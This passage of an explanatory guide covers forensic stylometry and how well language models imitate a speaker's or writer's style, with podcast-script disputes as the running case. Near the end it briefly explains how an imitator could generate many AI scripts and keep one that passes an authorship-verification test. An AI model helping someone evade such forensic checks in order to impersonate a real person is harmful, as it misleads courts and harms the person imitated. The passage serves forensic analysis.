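A matching order of topics can reveal a paraphrase that shares no sentences with the original. If every order of five topics were equally likely, two writers would choose the same one by chance once in 120 times. In practice few orders make sense, so coincidental matches are more common. Two podcasts about the same trial, for example, will probably both start with the crime. Matching digressions are therefore better evidence of copying than matching chronology.

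A similar general style is the weakest evidence of copying, because a user could get the dentist routine's clipped sentences and one-word ending by asking a model for them, without mentioning the host.

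## How do experts compare a disputed script with a speaker's known words?

A listener who thinks the dentist routine sounds like the host is relying on an impression. An expert can quantify the resemblance with stylometry, which measures style, usually by counting common words or short sequences of letters. Authorship verification compares a disputed text with texts known to be by a particular person to test whether that person wrote it.

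### From the *Federalist Papers* to Robert Galbraith

Stylometry's best-known success concerns the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to argue for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed twelve of them. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted ordinary words in the essays whose authors were known. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison hardly used it. Counts of many such words pointed to Madison for all twelve disputed essays. Conditions were unusually good, because there were only two serious candidates and both had left plenty of writing on the same subject in the same form.

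In 2013 the *Sunday Times* received a tip that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by an unknown author called Robert Galbraith. The newspaper asked Patrick Juola, a computer scientist, to compare the book with Rowling's one earlier novel for adults and with novels by three other British crime writers. Juola compared features such as word lengths and the hundred most common words, and Rowling was the most consistent match. She then admitted writing the book. The tests were useful, but one of the four candidates had to come closest, and Rowling was on the list only because of the tip.

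### Burrows's Delta

For a podcast, the analyst first collects episodes that both sides accept as the host's own work, preferably from the same period and in the same format as the disputed script. The analyst then removes anything the host did not compose, such as guests' answers, quotations and advertisements, along with the standard greeting, which any imitator could copy.

Experts then count words, and most methods concentrate on function words like "the", "of" and "so", because people use them whatever the topic. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, adds that writers choose these words largely unconsciously, which makes them harder to manipulate.

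The literary scholar John Burrows devised the most influential way of combining the counts, known as Delta. The analyst first standardizes each word's frequency by subtracting the average for a comparison population and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much that population varies. Suppose presenters use "so" 12 times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A disputed script that uses it 14 times per thousand words gets a score of (14 − 12) / 4 = 0.5. Here are invented scores for three words:

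| | "so" | "the" | "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed script | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Host | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Rival presenter | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Delta is the mean absolute difference between two sets of scores. For the disputed script and the host, it is

(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.30.

For the disputed script and the rival, it is

(1.0 + 1.4 + 1.0) / 3 ≈ 1.13.

The script is much closer to the host. A real analysis would use a hundred words or more, since three could easily match by chance. But even a good Delta analysis only ranks the candidates, so the host might still come first if a staff writer left out of the comparison wrote the script.

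### Choosing the comparison population

The scores in the table depend on the other presenters as well as on the host. The host uses "so" 14.8 times per thousand words, 0.8 more than the disputed script. That gap counts as a difference of 0.2. If the analyst had chosen a more uniform group of presenters, with a standard deviation of 1, the same gap would count as 0.8.

The choice of comparison group can also change how strong the evidence looks. The host gave one-word answers in 80% of episodes, and other presenters did so in 4% of theirs, so the likelihood ratio was 0.80 / 0.04 = 20. If the comparison group were deadpan comedians who gave such answers in 40% of their episodes, the ratio would be only 0.80 / 0.40 = 2.

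Someone arguing that the host wrote the script would therefore prefer a broad population, and the other side would prefer a group of similar performers. Brümmer and de Villiers (2014), in *What is the 'relevant population' in Bayesian forensic inference?*, ask which side should choose, and whether it should do so before or after anyone processes the evidence. For scripts, there is a good case for fixing the population beforehand, based on facts such as language, format and date. An analyst who notices the one-word answers and then selects only presenters who give them makes the habit worthless as evidence. If the two sides can't agree, the analyst can report the result for each side's population.

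### Impostors, shared sequences and grammar models

Delta compares whole profiles at once. In the impostors method, the analyst collects texts by other people who could plausibly have written the disputed one (the "impostors"). A program then repeatedly compares the disputed text with the host's work and the impostors' work, leaving out a random part of the features each time. If the host's work is closest in 90 rounds out of 100, the score is 0.9. The idea is that only the real author's work should stay closest as the features change.

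The result depends heavily on whether the impostors are the same kind of text as the disputed script. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test on chat logs in which the method was right 92% of the time when the impostors were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles. Newspaper columns would therefore probably make poor impostors for a comedy podcast.

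N-gram tracing measures how many short sequences appear in both texts, ignoring how often each one is repeated. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) used nine-character sequences and divided the number of different sequences the texts shared by the number in whichever text had fewer. If a disputed script contains 2,000 different sequences and 1,500 of them also occur in a larger collection of the speaker's work, the score is 0.75.

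Short character sequences can reflect a text's topic as well as its author's style. Nini and colleagues cite "f th", which occurs in "if the" but also in "grief therapy", so a program might match two scripts because both are about bereavement. Their method, LambdaG, reduces this risk by replacing most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels. "I found a label on the label maker" becomes something like "I V a N on the N N".

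LambdaG then estimates how probable each remaining word or label is, given what came before it in the sentence. It does this first with a model built from the host's sentences, then with models built from random sentences by other people. If "on" has a probability of 0.10 in the host's model and 0.02 in another, the ratio is 5. LambdaG averages the logarithms of these ratios across the comparison models and adds up the averages over the whole script. In tests on twelve collections of texts, it was the most accurate of eight methods on seven and second on four. Its accuracy ranged from about 70% on news articles to 95% on chat logs.

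A neural author embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. The network is trained on many authors so that texts by the same person get similar lists. One such system, LUAR, outperformed LambdaG on news articles and film reviews when given the whole text. But on a collection designed to separate authors from topics, LUAR was right only 61% of the time, against 87% for LambdaG, so some of its success elsewhere may have come from recognizing topics. The numbers are also hard to interpret, which is a disadvantage for an expert who has to explain the result in court.

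### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A Delta of 0.30 does not say how strong the evidence is. The analyst has to calibrate it, which means converting the raw score into a likelihood ratio by testing the method on cases whose answer is known. Suppose the analyst measures 200 pairs of scripts by the same presenter and 200 pairs by different presenters. If 40 of the same-presenter pairs and 4 of the others have distances close to 0.30, the likelihood ratio is

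(40 / 200) / (4 / 200) = 10.

Analysts usually use all the pairs rather than only those near one value. In logistic regression, the standard technique, the known pairs determine α and β in the equation

log(likelihood ratio) = α + β × score.

In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) compare the aim of calibration to weather forecasting. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

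The likelihood ratio of 10 could still mislead, because Delta measures how similar the disputed text is to the known one but not how typical it is. *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2016) explains that a score has to account for both. Two scripts may be only 0.30 apart because both are ordinary, in which case many other presenters would be just as close. The same distance between two very unusual scripts would be much stronger evidence.

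LambdaG takes typicality into account, but its raw scores greatly exaggerate the evidence. On the scale that Barlow and colleagues use, a score of 4 means that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the named person wrote the text than if someone else did. Many raw scores were between 50 and 100, and one exceeded 3,300. This is probably because the program counts every repetition as new evidence, even when a host who says "so anyway" forty times in an episode is showing a single habit.

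Repetition is a particular problem when someone imitates the supposed author. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she liked semicolons and used them even more often than she did. In a raw LambdaG score, each extra semicolon could count as further evidence that Debbie wrote the emails. According to Zeng and Nini, forensic linguists identified the impersonation because Debbie used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than he did.

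Barlow and colleagues propose multiplying the raw score by the proportion of a text's words that occur in it only once, so that repetitive texts get lower scores. This method beat logistic regression in 45% of their tests, and when it lost, it was usually close. It still needs a comparison population, but not hundreds of extra pairs for calibration.

Even after calibration, the evidence may be weak. Researchers grade likelihood ratios with Cllr, which is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that provides no information. Nini and colleagues' raw scores had a Cllr above 1 for all twelve collections, so they were misleading overall. Calibration brought Cllr down to 0.25 for chat logs but only to 0.89 for academic papers. A heavily edited podcast script may resemble the papers more than the chat logs.

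### From speech to text

A transcript also reflects the choices of whoever made it. Much of the research on speech uses the Fisher collection, 11,699 phone calls of up to ten minutes in which pairs of mostly unacquainted people discussed an assigned topic. The collection has two sets of human transcripts, one with capitals and full punctuation and the other in lowercase with almost no punctuation. In the punctuated set, the transcriber decided where each sentence ended, so a speaker's measured sentence length depends partly on the transcriber's decisions.

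*Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith, 2023) tested programs designed for written text on these calls. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random pair of transcripts from one speaker gets a higher similarity score than a random pair from two speakers. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. LUAR, one of the programs, scored 0.71 on the punctuated transcripts and 0.80 on lowercase transcripts of the same calls.

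Podcast transcripts often come from software that makes mistakes. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared five transcription systems on the same calls, with error rates from 14% to 32%. The errors did surprisingly little harm to attribution. In a test that partly controlled for topic, the attribution program LUAR scored 0.71 on the human transcripts and 0.74 on automatic ones with 21% errors. The transcription software may have made consistent errors for each speaker, which would help a program recognize that speaker.

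The researchers then replaced every word in the lowercase transcripts with "lucubratory". The programs still scored about 0.67, because they could use the length of each speaker's turns. On the punctuated transcripts, which divide the turns differently, the score fell to about 0.57. Part of a speaker's apparent style may therefore come from how the transcript was formatted.

Transcribing the disputed episode and the host's known episodes with the same software is an obvious precaution, but if the voice is cloned, the software may make the same errors in both. Those errors would make the host look like the author even if somebody else wrote the words. Comparing the original script file with the host's own script files would avoid this, if both survive.

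The analyst should not fill gaps in the host's known speech with newsletters or articles, because a program trained on someone's writing can be much worse at recognizing their speech. In *HANSEN*, Tripto, Uchendu and colleagues (2023) assembled 17 collections of spoken text, two of which also include writing by the same people. They graded programs by F1, which penalizes both wrong and missed identifications and has a maximum of 1. A program trained to recognize ten financial regulators from their written statements scored 0.58 on their speeches, 0.31 below its usual result on that collection. The same method scored 0.45 when trained on students' writing and tested on their speech, a drop of 0.55.

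### Co-hosts, guests and staff writers

People in conversation tend to adapt to each other, so a host may sound different with each guest. This could help explain some poor results for talk shows in HANSEN. The best method scored only 0.52 at telling ten speakers apart in a long-running American radio program, and 0.65 for the interview show *Face the Nation*. Tripto and colleagues suggest that guests had adapted to the hosts, and note that the hosts supplied a disproportionate share of the material. The best scores were higher when methods only had to decide whether two passages came from the same person, at 0.92 for the radio program and 0.72 for *Face the Nation*.

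Podcasts on Spotify gave much better results, with a score of 0.98 for ten speakers and 0.82 for a hundred. These figures may be too optimistic for a dispute between two scripts on different subjects, because Tripto and colleagues split very long recordings into segments. If a program was trained on one part of an episode and tested on another, it could have succeeded by recognizing the subject rather than the speaker.

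The host may also not have written the known texts. The regulators' speeches in HANSEN were carefully scripted and reviewed, so a program that seems to identify an official's style may partly be identifying a speechwriter's. If three staff writers produce a host's monologues, a match might show only that the disputed script came from the same writers' room, so the analyst needs to know who wrote each episode. Unscripted passages are more reliably the host's own, but they are a poor comparison for a polished monologue.

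### Same speaker or same subject?

Topic is harder to remove, because people return to the subjects they like. If a host talks about their father every week, a program can link two episodes by the word "father" without learning anything about style. Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith tested for this with three increasingly difficult tests on phone calls. The easiest did not control for topic. In the middle test, pairs from the same speaker were about different topics, while pairs from different speakers were about the same topic. In the hardest test, the pairs from different speakers were the two sides of a single call.

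They also removed the start of each transcript, because speakers gave their names there and the programs were using those names. The table gives AUC scores on the lowercase transcripts. It includes scores for StyloSpeaker, a later program that combines word counts, letter sequences, grammar and many other features (Aggazzotti and Smith, 2025, *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*).

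| Program | Trained on these calls? | Topics not controlled | Different speakers, same topic | Different speakers, same call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-letter sequences | No | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| LUAR | No | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Sentence-BERT | No | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Sentence-BERT | Yes | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| StyloSpeaker | Yes | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The programs that had not been trained on phone calls lost most of their ability to tell speakers apart when two people talked about the same things. Sentence-BERT, which mainly compares meaning, did much worse than guessing because it repeatedly matched the two sides of a conversation as the same speaker.

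After training, Sentence-BERT had the highest score in the table, but this does not mean it had learned to recognize style. It had probably learned that shared subject matter meant different speakers, because the two sides of a call had about 20% of their nouns in common, compared with 11% for one speaker's calls on different topics. In a real dispute, this rule would wrongly count two routines about labeling as evidence of two authors.

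StyloSpeaker may have benefited from the same shortcut. When Aggazzotti and Smith did not control for topic, its most useful features included "um", "er" and laughter. In the strictest test, "family" and "computer" ranked near the top. Aggazzotti and Smith urge caution in forensic use, and the study of automatic transcripts advises against using such methods in high-stakes cases. That study suggests that a score of about 0.70, the result without special training, may be more realistic. At that score, a pair of transcripts from two different people would look more alike than a pair from one person about three times in ten.

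These tests also used far more text than many disputes provide. Each speaker's side of a call had about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, and performance leveled off after roughly 75 turns, or about 1,000 words. The 70-word label-maker monologue is much too short for this kind of comparison.

### Who wrote a script and what it was made from

Authorship verification, even if it were always accurate, would show only whether the same person produced two texts. In a dispute over an imitation, both sides may agree that the speaker did not write it. Nobody claimed that George Carlin had written the *Dudesy* special, so its authorship was not in dispute. A verification score would have shown only how well the special imitated him, and the makers could have produced a good or poor imitation with or without using his recordings.

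Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, samples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. Authorship verification methods mostly classified the result as not written by the imitated person. This was correct, even though the model had used that person's writing to produce it.

Stylometry may also discard the best evidence of copying. LambdaG would remove mentions of the label maker, the spice jars and the cumin from the monologue because they reveal its topic. With enough text, the dentist routine might well score higher than the aunt routine, even though the aunt routine retells the monologue's story.

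To study what a script was made from, researchers would need different hypotheses. One might be that the imitator gave the model a transcript of the monologue, and the other that the imitator asked only for a deadpan routine about a tidy relative. Researchers would generate many scripts each way, using the same model and settings, and measure how close each came to the monologue. Suppose 300 of 1,000 scripts made with the transcript were at least as close as the disputed script, but only 6 of 1,000 made without it were. The likelihood ratio for a match at least that close would be 0.300 / 0.006 = 50.

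The measure of closeness would have to include the order of events, distinctive phrases and shared mistakes as well as common words. The researchers should choose the measure before they see the disputed script, and test it on hosts and subjects they did not use to develop it.

The scripts made without the transcript would need to be a fair comparison. If the researchers asked only for a bland joke, almost any resemblance to the host would look like evidence of copying. They should also try prompts that name the host or describe the host's manner, and ask human writers who know the show to imitate it from memory. Zeng and Nini's experiment, which was designed for a different purpose, included samples of the target's writing in every prompt, so the results can't show how much difference the samples made. It also used only one source text for each type of writing, so it did not test whether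 an analyst could identify which source the model had rewritten.

Researchers could run this kind of study for a transcript pasted into a prompt, or for a model fine-tuned on a host's episodes, because they can add the material or leave it out. They usually could not do this for a commercial model's original training. They would also need access to the version of the model that the imitator used. If the company had withdrawn that version, they would have to test another, and the likelihood ratio might not apply to the disputed script.

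## How well do language models imitate an individual's style?

Language models given a few samples of an ordinary person's writing usually produce text that matches that person's style poorly on statistical measures. Human readers are easier to convince, and a model trained further on one author's books can imitate that author better than professional writers can. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of podcast scripts, though one experiment used answers from a television debate. Newer versions have since superseded most of the models in these studies.

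### Emails, text messages and tweets

Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the style of another. The texts came from 60 British Twitter users, 46 people who wrote text and chat messages, and 76 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public after it collapsed. They tried four kinds of prompt. The simplest was a one-sentence instruction with samples of the target's writing. In the second, GPT-4o first wrote detailed instructions for itself. The third gave it the role of a specialist mimic and a list of features to watch, such as punctuation, rare words and typing errors. In the last, it wrote three plans, voted on them, wrote five drafts from the winning plan and voted again.

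Six verification methods compared the imitations with the target's known writing: LambdaG, n-gram tracing, LUAR, a version of the impostors method, and two neural networks, STAR and AdHominem. Most of the calibrated likelihood ratios favored an author other than the target, and elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over a one-sentence instruction. The methods rejected imitation tweets most strongly and emails least strongly. STAR strongly rejected the imitations in all three genres, while AdHominem's ratios were close to 1, which is little evidence either way.

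Zeng and Nini also checked whether imitations were harder to reject than genuine texts by the wrong person. Imitations were slightly harder to reject in every genre for LambdaG and the impostors method, but easier for LUAR and STAR. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher on imitations than on genuine texts by other people, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. These increases are partly due to both methods' low rejection rates on the genuine emails. Because a rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most 59% of those emails (1 / 1.69), and n-gram tracing at most 71% (1 / 1.40).

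The imitations probably stood out because people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does. Zeng and Nini cut the texts to equal length and measured the share of distinct words, how unpredictable the mix of words was (entropy), and how far a compression program could shrink each text. By all three measures, the imitations were more varied than the target's own writing. This is a convincing explanation for n-gram tracing, which looks for sequences that recur in a person's work. It is more speculative for LUAR and STAR, because it is hard to tell what a neural network is responding to. Zeng and Nini suspect that these two were partly detecting machine writing in general. They left GPT-4o's settings at their defaults, and a setting that makes its word choices more predictable might have narrowed this difference in variety.

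A model can vary its words within one text and still repeat itself across many. For *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had three models write thousands of tweets in the styles of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Each model's full set of imitation Trump tweets contained one to three distinct words per hundred, compared with nine in the real ones. The imitations covered only economics and health care, which would narrow their vocabulary, so the models' tendency to repeat words may not explain the whole difference. Still, an analyst with a long series of fake episodes might find repetition that no single episode would reveal.

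### Gemini's copied sentences

*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) compared six models that were current in January 2026. Each prompt contained three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. LUAR measured the distance between the new review and the samples. A review passed if the distance was below 0.265, the cutoff that best separated pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

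Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed most often, at 32.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. In the reviews it wrote from a simple prompt, 743 sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches when they compared each reviewer's own reviews with one another in a similar way. Even when a second prompt instructed the models not to copy any sentences or phrases, Gemini's output contained 690 exact matches. Gemini also adapted sentences, for example by replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) warns that writing assistants can also repeat sentences from a user's earlier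 documents.

Gemini ranked as the best mimic on distance scores alone, but a speaker alleging copying would have much better evidence in the repeated sentences than in the score.

Two features of the study's design made it easier for imitations to pass. First, Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144, and for five of the six models, consistent writers were easier to imitate. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Second, the cutoff was lenient for these writers. The six reviews chosen for each writer were on average only 0.13 apart, but an imitation could pass at twice that distance. A separate cutoff for each writer would have failed more of Gemini's attempts.

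A program that counted words could also tell, with about 87% accuracy, whether a review was written by a person or by one of the six models, and which model it was. Contractions were among its best clues. "I've", "it's" and "don't" each appear twice in the list of the 20 most useful words, probably because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. Some of the apparent difference in style may therefore be typography, which disappears when somebody reads a script aloud.

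### How much do samples help?

Another experiment seems to contradict Zeng and Nini's results for email. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models on 400 ordinary writers of emails, news articles, forum posts and blogs. A model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and wrote its own version from the summary. A verification program then judged whether the new version and the original had the same author. Wang and colleagues also ran four of the models with the summary alone. These are the shares of GPT-4o's texts that passed:

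| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 57% | 64% |
| Blogs | 8% | 19% |

The emails passed 96% of the time, but 85% still passed when GPT-4o had seen none of the person's writing. The program compared two texts with the same content and had probably learned to treat shared content as a sign of shared authorship. In Zeng and Nini's experiment, the content came from someone other than the target, and three of the six methods used texts with most content words masked. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement.

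Giving GPT-4o samples of a person's writing raised its pass rate by 2 to 11 percentage points. Using ten samples instead of two made little difference, and choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. In a follow-up with three models, a second program ranked who might have written each imitation email. The person being imitated was among the top five 69% of the time when the samples were random, but 36% when they were all on the same topic. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of a writer's range, so an imitator who pastes in five episodes about the host's father may do worse than one who picks five at random.

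### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, has produced much better imitations than prompting. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs. Both were asked to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Both received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

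In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from that prompt alone. For the second, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks and cut them into short passages. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages the test was based on.

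The 28 writers also acted as expert judges, but never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages too. No judge knew which passage in a pair was the AI's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI's passage. The figures for prompting are approximate conversions of the published odds ratios.

| Question | Judges | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
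| Which is closer to the author's style? | Experts | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General readers | 51% | 80% |
| Which is better written? | Experts | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General readers | 57% | 70% |

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, experts chose the AI passage over the human one 74% of the time, or about 2.8 to 1. The study expresses this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which is the odds of choosing the AI passage (2.8 to 1) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (1 to 2.8). This is about 2.8 squared, so it doesn't mean that experts preferred the AI passage eight to one, though it is easy to misread that way.

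The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explain part of the change. Before fine-tuning, they accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's detector score and its unpopularity with experts, but almost none of it afterward.

These results are impressive, but they do not show that readers would mistake the passages for the author's own work, because the judges only decided which of two imitations was closer to a real passage by the author. The second round also used only 30 short texts, one from each fine-tuned model. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test the passages with verification methods like Zeng and Nini's. If LUAR and STAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations partly because they read like machine writing, fine-tuned imitations might do much better, but this has not been tested.

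General readers often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 on style in the first round, while the experts scored 0.58. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons that the experts and 131 lay judges gave for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organization, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. One listener's opinion that a script "sounds just like" a host is therefore weak evidence, and may partly mean that the script is easy to follow.

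Other studies have scored imitations with software. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised automated scores for writing style and narrative voice to near the maximum in both English and Dutch. It argues that these qualities matter under EU copyright law because courts treat them as signs of originality. But a high score for "narrative voice" does not identify any of the creative elements that a claimant needs under Mio/konektra.

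*Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) used a classifier to judge models fine-tuned on five nineteenth-century novelists. The models' sentence structure was broadly similar to that of the novels. But the classifier also used Herman Melville's maritime themes and the names of Mark Twain's protagonists as clues, so a good score partly reflected subject matter.

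Fine-tuning is also cheap. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, and imitations were no better for authors with more published work. The cheapest case cost $25, including about $22 for training at $25 per million tokens, which pays for roughly 900,000 tokens, or 660,000 words. A host speaking alone at 150 words a minute would say that many words in about 73 hours, so a weekly one-hour show could supply enough material in a year and a half. It is unknown whether transcripts would work as well as novels.

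Chakrabarty and colleagues report that none of the passages repeated the training books verbatim. However, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make models reproduce passages from copyrighted books verbatim. Cooper disputes how that study measured these passages.

### Style and fair use

A close imitation of style can matter in a copyright case even though copyright doesn't protect style. Developers who copy books for training usually rely on fair use, and one factor in that defense is the effect on the market for the original. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that large numbers of competing AI books could count as market harm. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's works to imitate that author should not be fair use.

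The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues gives the argument some support, because the fine-tuned passages were cheap and readers liked them. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages to human ones. But readers in the experiment were not spending money and did not know which passages were AI-generated. The researchers acknowledge that disclosure might reduce the preference. The reduction could be large for a podcast if people listen because they like the host.

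### Speech on television

The experiment closest to a podcast imitation used *Question Time*, a BBC program on which politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play the original panelists and answer questions from thirty episodes. A representative sample of 948 people in the UK then read real and imitation answers and rated how authentic they seemed.

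In a study by Herbold and colleagues, people rated AI imitations higher than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they saw the two side by side. They gave real answers lower ratings when the researchers attached the wrong person's name, so they were not simply accepting any plausible answer.

ChatGPT's answers also differed measurably from the panelists'. The imitations rarely included "I think", had a more varied vocabulary and repeated more words from the question. Readers did not judge them less favorably for this, but in preliminary work a classifier separated real answers from imitations with 89% accuracy. The experiment is the clearest evidence that readers' judgments and statistical tests can give different results for the same kind of imitation.

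The real speakers were at a disadvantage because they had answered aloud, without time to prepare carefully, and participants read transcripts of their answers. A hesitation that sounds natural in a studio can look incoherent in writing. The result might change if people heard both answers in the same cloned voice, particularly if they already listened to the speaker every week.

Scripted speech also complicates statistical tests. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) compared Trump's teleprompter speeches with his off-the-cuff ones. The less typical a teleprompter speech was of scripted speech, the more improvisation it contained, and the transcripts mixed the prepared text with Trump's repetitions and interjections. This is another reason a host's unscripted chat is a poor comparison for a disputed script.

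### Famous speakers and newer models

In Alsadhan's experiment, programs could readily tell early-2025 models' imitations of famous people from the real poems and tweets, even though the models had probably seen those people's work in training. The prompts named Trump, Obama, Walt Whitman or William Wordsworth and gave a topic, but included no writing samples. A program that used only eight features detected the imitations about as well as a neural network did. The best clue was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The AI's texts were more regular than the human ones.

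This was an easier task than authorship verification, because the programs had trained on examples of both the real texts and the imitations.

Recent models have learned much more about individual writers. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single anonymous text without web access or a list of suspects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by people who had posted on Reddit more than 500 times in the past year. Claude Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, named the author of 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, 20% of those by writers it rated moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown writers.

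Recognizing a writer is different from imitating one, and a model may recognize a writer partly from the person's favorite subjects. But the results suggest that how much of someone's writing a model was trained on matters more than whether the person is famous. A model may recognize a little-known podcaster with hundreds of transcripts online more readily than a well-known actor who has published nothing.

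The imitation studies are limited evidence about a script made today because they used older models. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the only model Zeng and Nini tested and the only one Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned. Alsadhan also used it alongside others of similar age, as did Wang and colleagues. *Question Time* used an older version of ChatGPT for its imitations. Gupta and Ishihara used newer models, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all since released successors.

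Newer models are not necessarily better at imitating an individual's style, since GPT 5.2 failed every time in Gupta and Ishihara's test. But none of these studies gave the same imitation task to several generations of models, so they cannot show a trend. An expert in a current dispute should repeat the test with the model the imitator allegedly used.

### What a match or a mismatch proves

Suppose an episode appears in which a host seems to endorse a fraudulent investment, and the host denies having made it. An analyst tests a verification method on the host's genuine scripts and on imitations from several models. If it rejects 90% of the imitations and 15% of the genuine scripts, a rejection of the disputed script has a likelihood ratio of

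0.90 / 0.15 = 6

in favor of an imitation. This helps the host, though studio recordings or account records could easily outweigh it.

A mismatch can also support a false denial. A method that rejects machine-like writing in general will reject a script that the host asked a model to write and then approved. The host would still be responsible for publishing the script, despite not having composed it.

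An imitator who can run the same test can generate many scripts and pick one that passes. Claude Opus 4.5 passed Gupta and Ishihara's test only 2.5% of the time. But if every attempt had an independent 2.5% chance, someone who generated 40 scripts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past the test (1 − 0.975⁴⁰). Attempts at one person's style are not independent, because some people are easier to imitate than others. Still, the pass rate for one attempt understates the chance of success for someone who tries repeatedly. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks on verification systems succeeded up to 78% of the time.

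In a copyright dispute, a mismatch in style does not show that the producer made the script without using the host's episodes. GPT 5.2 never passed, even though every prompt included 2,100 words of the target's writing.

A close match in style does not prove that a model had samples of the person's writing. Most of GPT-4o's imitation emails passed as the person's own when it had only a summary of what the person had written. A human writer whose style happens to resemble the speaker's might also pass.

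The final prompt may not reveal what material an imitator used. *PersonalBench* (2026), a test of personalized writing, includes a two-step method. A model first reads samples of a person's work and writes a detailed profile of their style, including characteristic phrases. A second prompt then supplies the profile and asks for a new text. An imitator who used this method could produce a genuine log of the second step that contains no transcript of the speaker, so a claimant should also ask for logs of the earlier steps.

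A factual error can expose an imitation that gets the style right. In *Who are you?* (2026), an experiment on impersonating people in messages, the model's instructions include a short autobiography of the target and a warning that one incorrect detail could give it away. If a fake episode mentions the host's brother but the host has only sisters, that error may persuade a court more easily than a stylistic distance score.

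## What can a comparison of voices prove?

An imitator can copy a speaker's voice closely without writing anything like the speaker, so the voice needs separate tests. Experts use speaker comparison, which measures how much two recordings sound like the same voice. David Greene's complaint against Google includes a speaker comparison score, which is easy to mistake for a probability.

### How software scores two voices

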